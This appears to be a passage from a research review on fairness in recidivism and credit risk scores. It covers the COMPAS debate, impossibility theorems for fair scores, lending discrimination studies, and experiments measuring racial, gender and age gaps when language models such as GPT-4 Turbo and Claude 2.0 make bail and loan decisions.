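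Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates would affect defendants under a simple policy with one penalty for people below the cut-off and a harsher one for people above it. The difference between two groups' average penalties is the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in the share of each group above the cut-off. If a medium or high score in Broward County had added 30 days in jail, then among defendants who would not have re-offended, Black defendants would have spent an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants.

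Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching result for scores that are probabilities, without any cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- Within each group, a score of 30% means that 30% of the people with that score re-offend.
- Among people who do not re-offend, the average score is the same in both groups.
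- Among people who do re-offend, the average score is the same in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. A short version of the argument resembles Chouldechova's identity. Let x be the average score of people who do not re-offend and y the average score of those who do, and suppose x and y are the same in both groups. Under the first condition, the average score in a group equals its base rate p, so p = (1 − p)x + py. Rearranging gives x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y). Two groups with different values of p can have the same x and y only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

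Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. They did not recommend one condition over another. Their result holds whether a formula or a person produces the scores.

Neither proof explains why base rates differ or how large a gap is acceptable. A tool can also produce a gap without using race. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) cites research by Rudin and colleagues in which a model that used only age had a similar disparity in false positives and false negatives. The paper concludes that the disparity probably came from the data and not from COMPAS itself. That is a reasonable defence against a charge of disparate treatment, but it doesn't settle disparate impact, because a young defendant who would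 not have re-offended gets the same high risk score whatever the source of the disparity.

### Re-arrest is not re-offending

So far, this section has treated a new arrest as proof of a new crime. Bao, Zhou and colleagues object in *It's COMPASlicated* that nobody can observe crime itself, and that police are more likely to find it where they look for it. If officers patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, Black defendants will have more new arrests for the same conduct. Restricting the data to violent crime, which some researchers consider a fairer measure, may not solve the problem, because arrest rates for violent offences also vary with race.

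Possible bias in policing weakens Northpointe's defence in particular. If one in ten of the new arrests among flagged Black defendants was for conduct that would not have led to a white defendant's arrest, leaving those arrests out would lower the share of adverse predictions that proved right from 63% to 57% for Black defendants, below the 59% for white defendants. The one in ten is hypothetical, and no one knows the true figure, but 63% and 59% are so close that even a modest bias could reverse their order.

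The same bias affects what goes into a score. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled learning nothing from a Black man's three past arrests except that he had been living in the city, while a white man's three arrests suggested real trouble. COMPAS also includes a question about whether there is much crime in the defendant's neighbourhood, and the answer depends partly on what people consider crime.

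Pretrial tools also predict missed court dates, and the records of these have a similar weakness. Courts worry about defendants who flee, but the records count every absence. Bao and colleagues cite surveys in which people missed court because of work, scheduling or transport, all of which are related to race and class. A tool trained on absences may therefore recommend jail for someone who needs a text message reminder or a lift to court.

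*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how journalists built the Broward dataset. They dropped people without a new arrest if two years had not passed since their COMPAS rating, but kept equally recent cases with a new arrest. This left too many re-offenders in the data. Applying the same two-year rule to everyone lowers the share of defendants with a new arrest from 45.1% to 36.2%, according to the paper.

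The error hardly affects the false positive rates, because these depend only on people who did not re-offend. But it inflates the share of people predicted to re-offend who actually did. Correcting it lowers that share from 61% to about 52%, if the overall error rates stay the same. ProPublica's main finding still holds, but COMPAS looks less reliable than ProPublica reported.

Bao and colleagues list further problems. The choice of cut-off is arbitrary. The two-year period includes arrests after a case was over, which have no bearing on release before trial. As with any bail data, the records contain little information about people who stayed in jail. More broadly, they object to how computer scientists use the dataset. A new method that narrows a gap in the Broward data may not help real defendants, because judges may ignore the score and jurisdictions choose for themselves what counts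 as high risk. In one comparison of tools, the predicted chance of a new arrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% to 42%.

In Kentucky, the effect of a risk score depended on how judges used it. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Stevenson in which the gap between white and Black defendants' release rates seemed to widen after the state adopted the Public Safety Assessment, which judges in Dane County also used. Within any one county, though, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. The statewide gap grew because judges in different counties used the scores differently, which the tool's error rates would not show.

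### Untrained people and COMPAS

A score with unequal errors might still be worth using if it predicts much better than a judge. In January 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College cast doubt on whether COMPAS does, by comparing it with people who had no training in criminal justice. They paid 400 online workers to read short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from the Broward data, which gave each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record. Each worker judged 50 defendants, so 20 workers judged each defendant.

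The workers' majority view was right for 67% of defendants and COMPAS was right for 65.2%, a difference small enough that it could be chance. Dartmouth College also reports that a formula using only age and the number of prior convictions did as well as COMPAS. The company behind COMPAS, equivant, objected to the claim that the tool used 137 pieces of information. According to its *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of these describe a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. If so, COMPAS is simpler than Dressel and Farid thought, but its accuracy in their comparison is unchanged.

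A second group of 400 workers saw each defendant's race, and their accuracy was almost the same, at 66.5%. Hiding race from the first group did not make its errors equal across races. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) reports that, among defendants who did not re-offend, the first group wrongly predicted a new crime for 45% of Black defendants and 25% of white defendants. For the second group, the figures were 41% and 32%. The gap was narrower, but the second group also rated Black defendants slightly riskier, by about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. Because the two groups were different people, it is hard to say how knowing race affected the predictions.

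Tan and colleagues found that the workers and COMPAS both relied mainly on prior convictions and age. Both were wrong for 19% of defendants, and nothing in the recorded facts distinguished these defendants from the rest. Combining the two sets of predictions barely helped. Some of the errors seem to come from the limited information in a short criminal record, so another reader of the same record, human or machine, will probably make many of them too.

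Dressel and Farid's design may have favored the workers. The 67% figure is for 20 people voting together, while individual workers averaged 62%, and a bail hearing usually has one judge. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, published in a journal of the US courts, argues that the algorithm beats individuals and only matches the group of 20. The workers also learned after each answer whether it was right, which judges seldom do.

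Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 people and varied these conditions. On the original task they got nearly the same result: people were 64% accurate and COMPAS 65%. They then asked participants to predict new arrests for violent crime, which only 11% of defendants had. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, people with feedback 83%, and people without feedback 60%. Participants overestimated the danger even though the researchers repeatedly told them how rare new arrests were.

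A rule that nobody will re-offend would also score 89%, so Lin and colleagues also tested how well people and tools ranked defendants by risk. They used data from another tool, the Level of Service Inventory, which added facts about work, education and drug use to the criminal record. In the group with the lowest rate of re-offending, the half that people rated riskiest contained 58% of the re-offenders, hardly better than picking at random. The half that the tool rated riskiest contained 74%, and the half that the researchers' own statistical model rated riskiest contained 80%. People did well when a few facts were enough and somebody corrected them, but having more information about a defendant helped them almost not at all.

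### Prices and refusals in lending

Credit researchers often look for price differences that risk cannot explain. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) did this for American mortgages in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, using the prices that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set for default risk. These two government-sponsored companies take on that risk for many mortgages, so if two borrowers have the same risk price but pay their lenders different interest rates, the difference can't be compensation for expected defaults.

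Latino and Black borrowers paid significantly more than other borrowers with equivalent risk, especially in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Bartlett and colleagues estimated that this cost them more than $450 million a year. The gap was about as large at online FinTech lenders as at other lenders for loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, including those issued from 2009 to 2015.

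Bartlett and colleagues had higher estimates in their 2019 working paper. They found that Latino and Black borrowers paid an extra 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on loans to buy a home and 3.6 on refinancing, for a total of $765 million a year. On a $200,000 loan, 7.9 basis points is $158 a year. They also estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but found that FinTech lenders did not discriminate in approvals. A program that never meets the applicant may therefore remove one source of unequal treatment but leave another, such as charging more to people who are less likely to shop around.

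Bowen and colleagues report that Bhutta and colleagues (2022) and Hurtado and Sakong (2024) used confidential mortgage data and found that applicants' recorded characteristics other than race explain most of the racial gap in approvals. This is good evidence against widespread disparate treatment by loan officers. It is weaker evidence that the process is fair overall, because a credit score counts as a legitimate explanation in such a study even if the score is less accurate for one group.

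*How Costly is Noise?* (2021), by Blattner and Nelson, examines this kind of unequal accuracy. In an invented example, two groups each have 100 applicants, 80 of whom would repay, and the lender refuses anyone whose estimated default risk is above 15%. Applicants in group A have long credit histories, which let the lender separate 60 people with a 5% risk from 40 with a 42.5% risk. It lends to the 60 and refuses the 40, 23 of whom would have repaid. Applicants in group B have almost no credit history, so the lender gives them all the average risk of 20% and refuses everyone, including the 80 who would have repaid.

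The scores in this example are calibrated in both groups and the base rates are equal, yet the false positive rate is 29% in group A and 100% in group B. Equal base rates allow a score to satisfy every criterion, but they don't guarantee that it will. Changing the cut-off or removing bias from the formula would not help group B much. The lender needs better information about people in group B, such as records of their rent payments.

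More flexible statistical models may get more out of the information a lender already has, but sorting borrowers more finely lowers the price of credit for some and raises it for others. One group may get more of the increases. A flexible model can also combine facts that each reveal little about race into a proxy for it. Bowen and colleagues cite research by Fuster and colleagues (2022) on machine learning in credit markets when they raise the problem of proxies.

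*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited a large American online lender by comparing its profits on loans to different groups. If a lender sets prices accurately, these loans should be about equally profitable, and unusually high profits from one group suggest that its members pay too much. The audit found that the lender's algorithm favoured Black borrowers and men, partly because the underwriting model underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women. Correcting the model would make loans more expensive for Black borrowers, which a regulator concerned about access to credit might not welcome. The result comes from one lender, but it shows that errors in a credit model can favour a group one might expect them to hurt, so the direction of a bias needs to be measured.

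### What may carry over to language models

The same arithmetic applies to language models. If a model's adverse decisions are right equally often in two groups with different base rates, its error rates will differ between the groups, however it reached those decisions. Researchers can therefore check whether base rates could explain a gap in error rates. Broward County's base rates alone could produce false positive rates of 42% and 26%, but a much larger gap, or one in the opposite direction, would need another explanation. A language model can also do worse than COMPAS on both equal reliability and equal error rates, since nobody fitted it to make its predictions equally reliable for each group.

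The faults in the records carry over to any test that uses them. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, gave language models the same 1,000 defendants that Dressel and Farid used, so a "correct" answer again means a correct guess about arrest. A model given a defendant's file will also receive a list of prior arrests that past policing produced. It might handle that list better than a formula that only counts arrests, for example by taking into account that prosecutors dropped a charge or that a defendant missed court because of a hospital stay. But an officer's description of the defendant, which COMPAS did not receive, might equally sway the model's answer.

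Wang and colleagues trained models on data from Broward County and from Kentucky and found that they predicted less well when moved from one place to the other. They recommend building a tool on local data and updating it regularly. A general language model is not built or updated this way for the court that consults it. It also gets no feedback when it judges one case at a time. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, participants who got no feedback greatly overestimated violent crime. Whether language models make the same mistake needs to be tested, but a court that simply types a case into a chatbot cannot refit the model to local outcomes, which is the usual remedy for a statistical score.

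In lending, an auditor can often trace a scorecard's errors to the records of loan defaults used to build it. A language model's judgments about who is a good borrower may come from news stories, novels and internet forums, and could be more or less prejudiced than those records.

The largest difference between the older scores and language models is in how race can affect a decision. COMPAS reportedly does not use race, so the argument over it was mostly about disparate impact. The older records can't show how often race, or a name that suggests it, changes a language model's decision, because names were not an input to the older formulas.

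## Language models tested on past defendants and borrowers

Researchers can test a language model on old court and credit records. They turn one row of a table into text, ask the model whether the person will re-offend or default, and compare the answer with the recorded outcome. For defendants, several teams reused the short descriptions that Dressel and Farid gave their online workers, with or without the person's race. A "zero-shot" prompt contains only the case at hand, while a "few-shot" prompt first lists some past cases with their outcomes.

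Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, ran an early test of this kind at the AI company Anthropic. They chose the task of predicting re-offending to show that a model can acquire a troubling ability nobody planned, and they do not think anyone should use language models for this purpose. They put 50 random Broward County cases with outcomes in the prompt, then compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Larger models were more accurate. The largest, with 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), was right for 63% of defendants, compared with 66% for COMPAS.

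Stating the defendant's race in the prompt made no significant difference to accuracy, but it changed how errors were distributed between Black and white defendants. The largest model's false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.5 times the rate for white defendants when the prompt omitted race and 2.21 times when it included race. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

The model looks less fair than COMPAS by that ratio, but it raised fewer false alarms in both groups. With race in the prompt, it wrongly flagged 30% of Black and 12.6% of white defendants who did not re-offend, while COMPAS flagged 45% and 24%. (The model's two rates imply a ratio nearer 2.4 than 2.21.) The difference between the groups was also smaller, at 17 percentage points instead of 21. Since the model was slightly less accurate overall, it must have missed more of the people who did re-offend.

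### Three models and 1,000 defendants

Mallari and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and the smaller Mistral NeMo on the 1,000 defendants from Dressel and Farid's experiment, using zero-shot prompts and running each test three times. In this sample, 47.6% of defendants re-offended. All three models predicted a higher rate, while the predictions of the online workers and COMPAS were close to the true rate. The models overestimated the rate most for Hispanic defendants, then white, then Black defendants. They still predicted re-offending most often for Black defendants, at a rate almost 50% higher than for the other two groups, because Black defendants' actual rate was higher.

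On average, the models' accuracy was within two points of COMPAS's, and the best of them came close to matching it only when the prompt stated the defendant's race. A model that is about as accurate as COMPAS but predicts re-offending more often raises more false alarms and misses fewer re-offenders, which makes it a worse tool for defendants who would not have re-offended.

The models matched the majority of online workers for 83% to 87% of defendants, but matched COMPAS for only 60% to 67%. The workers and COMPAS agreed for 69%. Mallari and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions resemble human ones. This may be partly because the models and workers read the same short description, which COMPAS did not use. A model that shares so many answers with lay readers will also share many of their mistakes, so it is a poor independent check on their decisions.

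The models' predictions also changed when the prompt included the COMPAS score or the workers' answers, which it attributed to "expert judges". The models became more accurate and predicted re-offending less often, with the COMPAS score having the larger effect.

Mallari and colleagues showed GPT-4o and Llama a photo of someone else who matched the defendant's demographics, taken from a research database. With the photo, the models generally predicted less re-offending and were more accurate, although the results for Black defendants were mixed. The results were similar with randomly chosen faces and with a placeholder image that showed no race or gender. The researchers concluded that the mere presence of a photo changed the decisions.

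An added instruction could also explain some or all of the change. GPT-4o refused to answer most questions with photos, so the researchers added an instruction to every prompt with an image, and to no text-only prompts, telling the model that it was a judge deciding how likely a person was to re-offend. Either explanation is worrying, because neither a blank picture nor a job title gives the model any information about the defendant.

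The models' written explanations do not make clear how they used race. For example, GPT-4o predicted that a 21-year-old Black man with no criminal record who faced a battery charge would not re-offend. It first wrote that his race "may also be a factor to consider" because of racial disparities in criminal justice, but the answer does not show whether race raised or lowered its estimate of his risk.

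### Similar accuracy, unequal errors

In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on the Broward data and compared Black defendants with everyone else. The model was about equally accurate for both groups, at 65.7% for Black defendants and 66.3% for the others. But among people who did not re-offend, it wrongly predicted a new crime for 44% of Black defendants and 11% of the others.

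| | False positive rate, Black defendants | False positive rate, comparison group | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 44.8% | 23.5% (white) | 21 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's largest model, 2022, told race | 30% | 12.6% (white) | 17 | 2.2 as published |
| GPT-3.5, told race | 44.0% | 10.7% (all others) | 33 | 4.1 |
| Random forest, told race | 34.0% | 14.1% (all others) | 20 | 2.4 |

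Liu and colleagues trained the random forest, a conventional statistical model, on the same data. The comparison groups differ, so small gaps between the rows mean little, but GPT-3.5 differs clearly from the others.

Rough calculations from the published figures indicate that GPT-3.5 flagged about three quarters of the Black defendants who re-offended and 30% of the other re-offenders. An estimated two thirds of its adverse predictions were right in each group. It therefore came close to predictive parity, the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, but the gaps in its error rates were far larger than COMPAS's. The gap in false positive rates was also much wider than Broward County's unequal base rates alone would explain.

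When Liu and colleagues left race out of the prompt, the gap fell from 33 points to 16, so mentioning race seems to have caused about half of it. The rest is hard to attribute, partly because the prompt included COMPAS's risk label for each defendant. GPT-3.5's answers therefore partly repeated COMPAS's assessment, which might otherwise have served as a comparison. Liu and colleagues also tested only one model with one prompt.

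*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o-mini, given a zero-shot prompt, with four conventional models on 6,172 Broward defendants. GPT-4o-mini's predictions of whether defendants would re-offend were right 64% of the time, compared with an average of 65% for the conventional models. But the share of people it predicted would re-offend differed by 61 points between racial groups, compared with 29 points for the conventional models. The gaps between groups in true and false positive rates averaged 62 points for GPT-4o-mini and 26 for the conventional models.

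These results are hard to reconcile with Mallari and colleagues' findings. If Black defendants get "yes" answers at one and a half times the rate of white defendants, the gap between the two rates cannot exceed 33 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller model than GPT-4o and the two teams worded their prompts differently, so either the model or the wording might explain the difference. A court could not treat a reassuring result from one prompt as evidence about another prompt.

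Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, but only on Adult, a table from the 1994 US census, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini (83% against 77%), but its average gap in error rates between men and women was wider (23 points against 17). The conventional models did better than both, with 85% accuracy and a 9-point gap. These results may not hold for the stronger models released since, or for predicting arrest instead of income.

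Two papers used other court records. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), GPT-4o-mini compared defendants and judged which was more likely to re-offend. Its judgments added no significant information to the facts already on record. The model's explanations relied heavily on past arrests and convictions, which usually help predict re-offending but did not in this dataset. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) tested small open models on a dataset where a random forest reached 76% accuracy. The models were more accurate when they answered immediately than when they first wrote out their reasoning, though the paper warns that this result may reflect chance patterns in the data.

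### Loans in Ghana, Germany and the United States

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on German Credit, a public table of bank customers, and found that it called 98% of both women and men good risks. The approval rates differed by less than half a percentage point, so the model almost exactly satisfied demographic parity, a measure of fairness. But it was right for only 47% of women and 56% of men, about as often as a coin toss, so its decisions were useless. The researchers suspect that the vague column names gave the model too little information.

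In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States, writing each row of data in different formats. The default format, JSON, lists labels and values, such as "age: 32, sex: female". Another, called LIFT, turns the row into an ordinary English sentence, such as one about a 32-year-old woman who wants a 48-month loan for her education. Both formats contain the same facts, so an ideal model would make the same decision with either one.

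When loan applications were presented in JSON, none of the language models beat logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, and many did no better than a rule that approves or refuses everybody. A few modestly beat the formula in other formats, but the best format depended on the model and the country. Some formats that raised accuracy also widened the gap between men and women. Adding up to eight example cases usually improved accuracy, but in some formats it shifted the gap in the Ghanaian data by more than 10 points. Two models that their makers had trained further on financial text were no more accurate in JSON, and one of them had some of the largest gender gaps.

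The size of those gaps calls for caution. Azime and colleagues measured equal opportunity, meaning the difference in approval rates between men and women who deserved approval. The largest gap for any model in the default format was 17 points, for Google's Gemma-2-27b-it on the American data. But they also tested a program that guessed at random, with no bias towards either sex, and its gaps were 35 points on the American data and 38 on the German. Gaps that large can arise by chance because the test sets held only about 120 to 290 applicants, and only some of those were women who deserved approval. The table is therefore weak evidence about which model treats women worse, though the changes between formats are good evidence that wording affects decisions.

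The choice of fairness criterion matters as much. Gemma's 17-point gap on the American data shrinks to 4 points under demographic parity, which compares the approval rates of all men and all women. Someone who reported only that measure would probably call the model fair.

Azime and colleagues also tried to trace which words influenced the answers. In the American data, the loan's identification number seemed to have a strong effect, although they describe this part of their work as inconclusive. The number should have no bearing on credit, but anything in the prompt can affect a language model's answer, so a lender would have to remove such details first.

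Li and colleagues used a larger credit dataset of 30,000 customers to test predictions of who would default on a payment. GPT-4o-mini was right for 78% of customers and conventional models for 81%. GPT-4o-mini's error rates differed by an average of 12 points between the sexes, compared with 2 for the conventional models, but by 1 point between age groups, compared with 5. The average of its accuracy on customers who defaulted and its accuracy on those who paid was only 56%, when giving everyone the same answer would score 50%. As with the German data, a small gap may only mean that most people got the same answer.

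### Whether a model's 30% means 30%

A "yes" or "no" doesn't show how sure a model is. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested whether the probabilities given by 17 models were calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. The models estimated the chance that a person in 2018 US census data earned more than $50,000. Although this is not a credit or bail decision, the data have no selective labels, because the census records an income for everyone surveyed.

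The researchers had the model choose between answers A and B and read off the probability it gave to each letter. Separately, they asked it to write down the probability as a number. They then sorted people into ten bands by score and measured how far the scores in each band were from how often the outcome actually occurred.

With the multiple-choice method, GPT-4o mini's scores were wrong by 24 percentage points on average. When it wrote its score as a number instead, the error fell to 5 points. Logistic regression, fitted to data on 1.5 million people, was wrong by 3 points. Most other models tuned to follow instructions, as chatbots are, also did better when they wrote a number. In the multiple-choice test, these models tended to give scores near 0% or 100%, even when the facts could not justify such certainty. The scores of models without this tuning tended towards 50%.

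The models' scores were informative despite being poorly calibrated. In the multiple-choice test, GPT-4o mini scored a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner 85% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression. But when the researchers turned scores into decisions with a cut-off at 50%, both were 74% accurate, because GPT-4o mini ranked people well but gave many of them scores on the wrong side of the cut-off. The excess of "yes" answers about re-offending in Mallari and colleagues' test might have a similar cause. If so, a court could correct it by moving the cut-off, but it would need a numerical score from the model and a set of local outcomes.

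Calibration also differed by race in some models. The gap was largest in Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, which scored Black people on average 17 and 13 points lower, respectively, than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. A lender who applied a single cut-off to such scores would hold Black applicants to a higher standard than Asian applicants. Most of the other models showed no gap this large, and in some untuned models the gap was reversed.

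### What old public records can test

These tests count a model's answer as right if it matches the record, but some records contain a decision instead of an outcome. Azime and colleagues asked the models whether Ghanaian applicants would repay, but scored the answers against whether the bank had granted the loan. The data came from a study of gender discrimination by Ghanaian banks. If a bank refused a woman unfairly, a model that predicted she wouldn't repay would be scored as correct.

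Records that include outcomes still have selective labels, meaning that they show outcomes only for defendants who were released and borrowers who received loans. Re-arrest records also reflect uneven policing. Testing a newer model on these records fixes neither problem.

A language model may also have already seen the test, because the tables are public and its training text comes largely from the internet. Bordt and Nori (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, note that a model that has read the table has in effect been fitted to the test. One way to check is to show the model several consecutive rows and ask for the next one word for word. Using such methods, a second 2024 paper with the same main title found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many popular tables. According to *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026), German Credit and Adult are at high risk of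 memorisation, and none of five papers it examined on language models and tables had checked for it.

Tests of word-for-word recall can miss subtler knowledge of a dataset. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, instead asked models to fill in hidden cells from five options or to tell a real row from four altered ones. They found clear evidence of prior exposure for four of eight public tables. Their minimum standard was that a model beat random guessing, which is a weak standard because general knowledge of jobs and wages would help with some of the questions. They did not test the COMPAS data.

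GPT-4o would have scored far above 65% if it had memorised which Broward defendants re-offended. But it may have read ProPublica's articles and the many later papers on the dataset, which report that Black defendants in Broward County had more new arrests, and it could apply that pattern to a prompt it recognised. It is unknown how much this affects the racial gaps. Testing on a court's own unpublished cases would reduce the problem.

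Researchers' choice of test cases can also make a model look fairer. Li and colleagues noticed that earlier papers often used equal numbers from each group and each outcome, which removes any difference in base rates. When they switched from a balanced sample of the census data to one with the natural mix, which a bank or court would face, the gap in favourable predictions more than doubled and the equal opportunity gap grew by half.

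The tables are old as well. German Credit records bank balances in Deutschmarks, which Germany stopped using in 2002, and the Broward scores date from 2013 and 2014. More importantly, the rows contain no names, police narratives or letters from applicants, so these tests provide little evidence of how a model responds to the proxies in ordinary text.

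## Paired loan applications that differ only in race

A paired test of lending gives a language model two versions of a loan application, one from a Black applicant and one from a white applicant, and compares its answers. The income, debts and house are the same in both versions, and the law forbids lenders to use race to judge risk, so the answers should be the same. The test therefore doesn't require knowing whether the borrower would have repaid.

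Economists devised this method to test employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a well-known 2004 study in which résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so such studies compare averages over many different résumés. A language model keeps no memory between separate requests, so researchers can submit the same application to it under both races.

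Gao and colleagues' own test, also about hiring, shows how the results are counted. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 24,024 pairs of job candidates who differed only in name. The model gave both candidates the same answer in all but 1,396 pairs. In 953 of those it advanced only the candidate with the white-sounding name, and in 443 only the one with the Black-sounding name. The difference is 510 pairs out of 24,024, so the gap in callback rates is 2.1 percentage points. If names had no effect, the 1,396 disagreements should split about evenly. The standard McNemar's test gives the probability that a split at least this uneven would arise by chance.

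The candidate's name changed the answer in 5.8% of pairs. This is nearly three times the gap, because changes in opposite directions cancel out when the gap is calculated. A model with no gap may therefore still be deciding some cases by name.

### Seventy kinds of decision

Anthropic ran an early broad audit of its own model, Claude 2.0. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model draft 96 yes-or-no questions about a person and kept the 70 that were well formed. Eleven were about financial decisions, such as approving a mortgage or raising a credit limit. Others were about parole, organ transplants or allowing an online comment. Each question described the person in a paragraph, and "yes" was always the answer the person would want.

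The researchers filled in each question with every combination of nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 prompts. They recorded the model's probability p of answering "yes" and converted it to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The conversion matters because when p is already 95%, it can rise only slightly for a favoured group. A group's "discrimination score" is its log odds minus those of a 60-year-old white man. A score of +1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%.

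Claude 2.0 gave more favourable answers about women, non-binary people and all four non-white groups than about white men, and less favourable answers about people over 60. It favoured Black over white people in almost every question. Emotional wording increased the differences and a formal list of facts reduced them, but neither reversed them.

When names replaced the explicit labels, the racial differences were much smaller, and the difference for Black people was no longer statistically significant. The choice of names may explain this, since human raters matched only 58% of the supposedly Black names to Black people, compared with 100% of the white and Asian names.

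Tamkin and colleagues offer two guesses, neither of which they tested, about why the model favoured these groups. The people who rated its answers during training may have had different preferences from the typical American voter, or training to counter racism and sexism may have taught the model a general preference for the groups it was meant to protect. They also warn that a good result on their test would not be enough to justify using a model for such decisions.

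The wording sometimes differed between versions of a question, because a language model filled in the details and was allowed to smooth the grammar. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, removed these differences in 65 scenarios adapted from the original questions. They found that GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both favoured Black people. Wording differences alone are therefore unlikely to explain the preference in Claude 2.0.

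Christian and Mazor also wrote a version of each scenario that mentioned neither race nor gender. Adding those details moved GPT-4.1's log odds by 3.85 on average, counting shifts in either direction. A shift that size would turn an even chance into 98%, but would change little if the model was already sure of its answer. The average score for each group therefore only partly shows how much these details mattered.

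### A thousand mortgage applications in six versions

Bowen and colleagues studied one kind of decision in much more detail and found a racial gap in the opposite direction. They used 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022, which lenders reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). The public HMDA records don't include credit scores, so the researchers gave each application three made-up scores: 640 (fair), 715 (good) and 790 (very good). Combining two races with three scores produced six versions of each application, or 6,000 prompts.

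A prompt listed the loan amount, the property's value, the applicant's income, the state, the credit score and a line such as "Race: Black". It also gave the loan as a share of the property's value (loan-to-value) and debt payments as a share of income (debt-to-income), two ratios that lenders use to judge risk. The model had to reply with 1 for approval or 0 for refusal and choose an interest rate from 3% to 10% in half-point steps. The main model was GPT-4 Turbo, released by OpenAI in 2024.

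For version m of application i, the researchers estimated this equation:

y(i,m) = β₁ × CreditScore(i,m) + β₂ × Black(i,m) + φ(i) + u(i,m)

Here y is the model's decision or its interest rate, Black is 1 for the Black versions and 0 for the white ones, and u is the unexplained remainder. The loan fixed effect, φ(i), is a separate constant for each application that accounts for everything the six versions share, such as the income and the house. β₂ is therefore the average difference between Black and white versions of the same application.

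GPT-4 Turbo approved about 96% of the white versions of the applications and 87% of the Black versions, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. It therefore refused Black applicants roughly three times as often. It also proposed interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants.

Because the researchers also varied the credit score, they could express the racial gap in credit-score points. Raising the score by 61 points, one standard deviation, raised the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points. Describing the applicant as Black instead of white lowered the approval rate by 8.5 percentage points, equivalent to lowering a white applicant's score by about 120 points (8.5/4.3 × 61). The same calculation for interest rates gives about 30 points.

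The racial gap was wider for riskier loans. For applicants with a credit score of 654, one standard deviation below average, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the interest rate gap was 47 basis points. For applicants whose debt-to-income ratio was one standard deviation above average, the approval gap was about 15 percentage points.

Some of this pattern arises because GPT-4 Turbo approved nearly every strong application, which left hardly any room for a racial gap among them. Bowen and colleagues also analyzed the odds of approval, which avoids this problem. In that analysis, the label "Black" cut the odds of approval to about 30% of those for a white applicant, and most estimates of how this penalty varied with risk were too small to distinguish from chance. Still, applicants with weaker files would lose the most loans.

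In another test, the prompts named other groups or left race out. Compared with applicants of unstated race, white applicants were approved 0.8 points more often, Hispanic applicants 1.2 points less often and Black applicants 7.7 points less often. The gap between Black and white applicants therefore came mostly from a penalty for the label "Black" and only slightly from a bonus for "White". GPT-4 Turbo also approved 70-year-olds 1.6 points less often than 30-year-olds and charged them 17 basis points more, which fits the age penalty in Claude 2.0. It did not treat men and women significantly differently.

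It isn't clear why GPT-4 Turbo penalised Black applicants when Claude 2.0 favoured them. The models came from different companies. The prompts also differed, because Tamkin and colleagues described people in sympathetic paragraphs that leaned towards "yes", while Bowen and colleagues listed only figures. The difference in company can't alone explain the results, because two later Claude models also penalised Black applicants in the mortgage test.

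### What 47 basis points cost

Bowen and colleagues work out the cost for a borrower with a credit score of 654 and a loan of $334,000, the average in the HMDA data. They start from the 2022 average rate of 4.78%. GPT-4 Turbo's response to the lower score adds 63 basis points, so a white applicant pays 5.41%. The racial gap at that score adds another 47 basis points for a Black applicant, who pays 5.88%.

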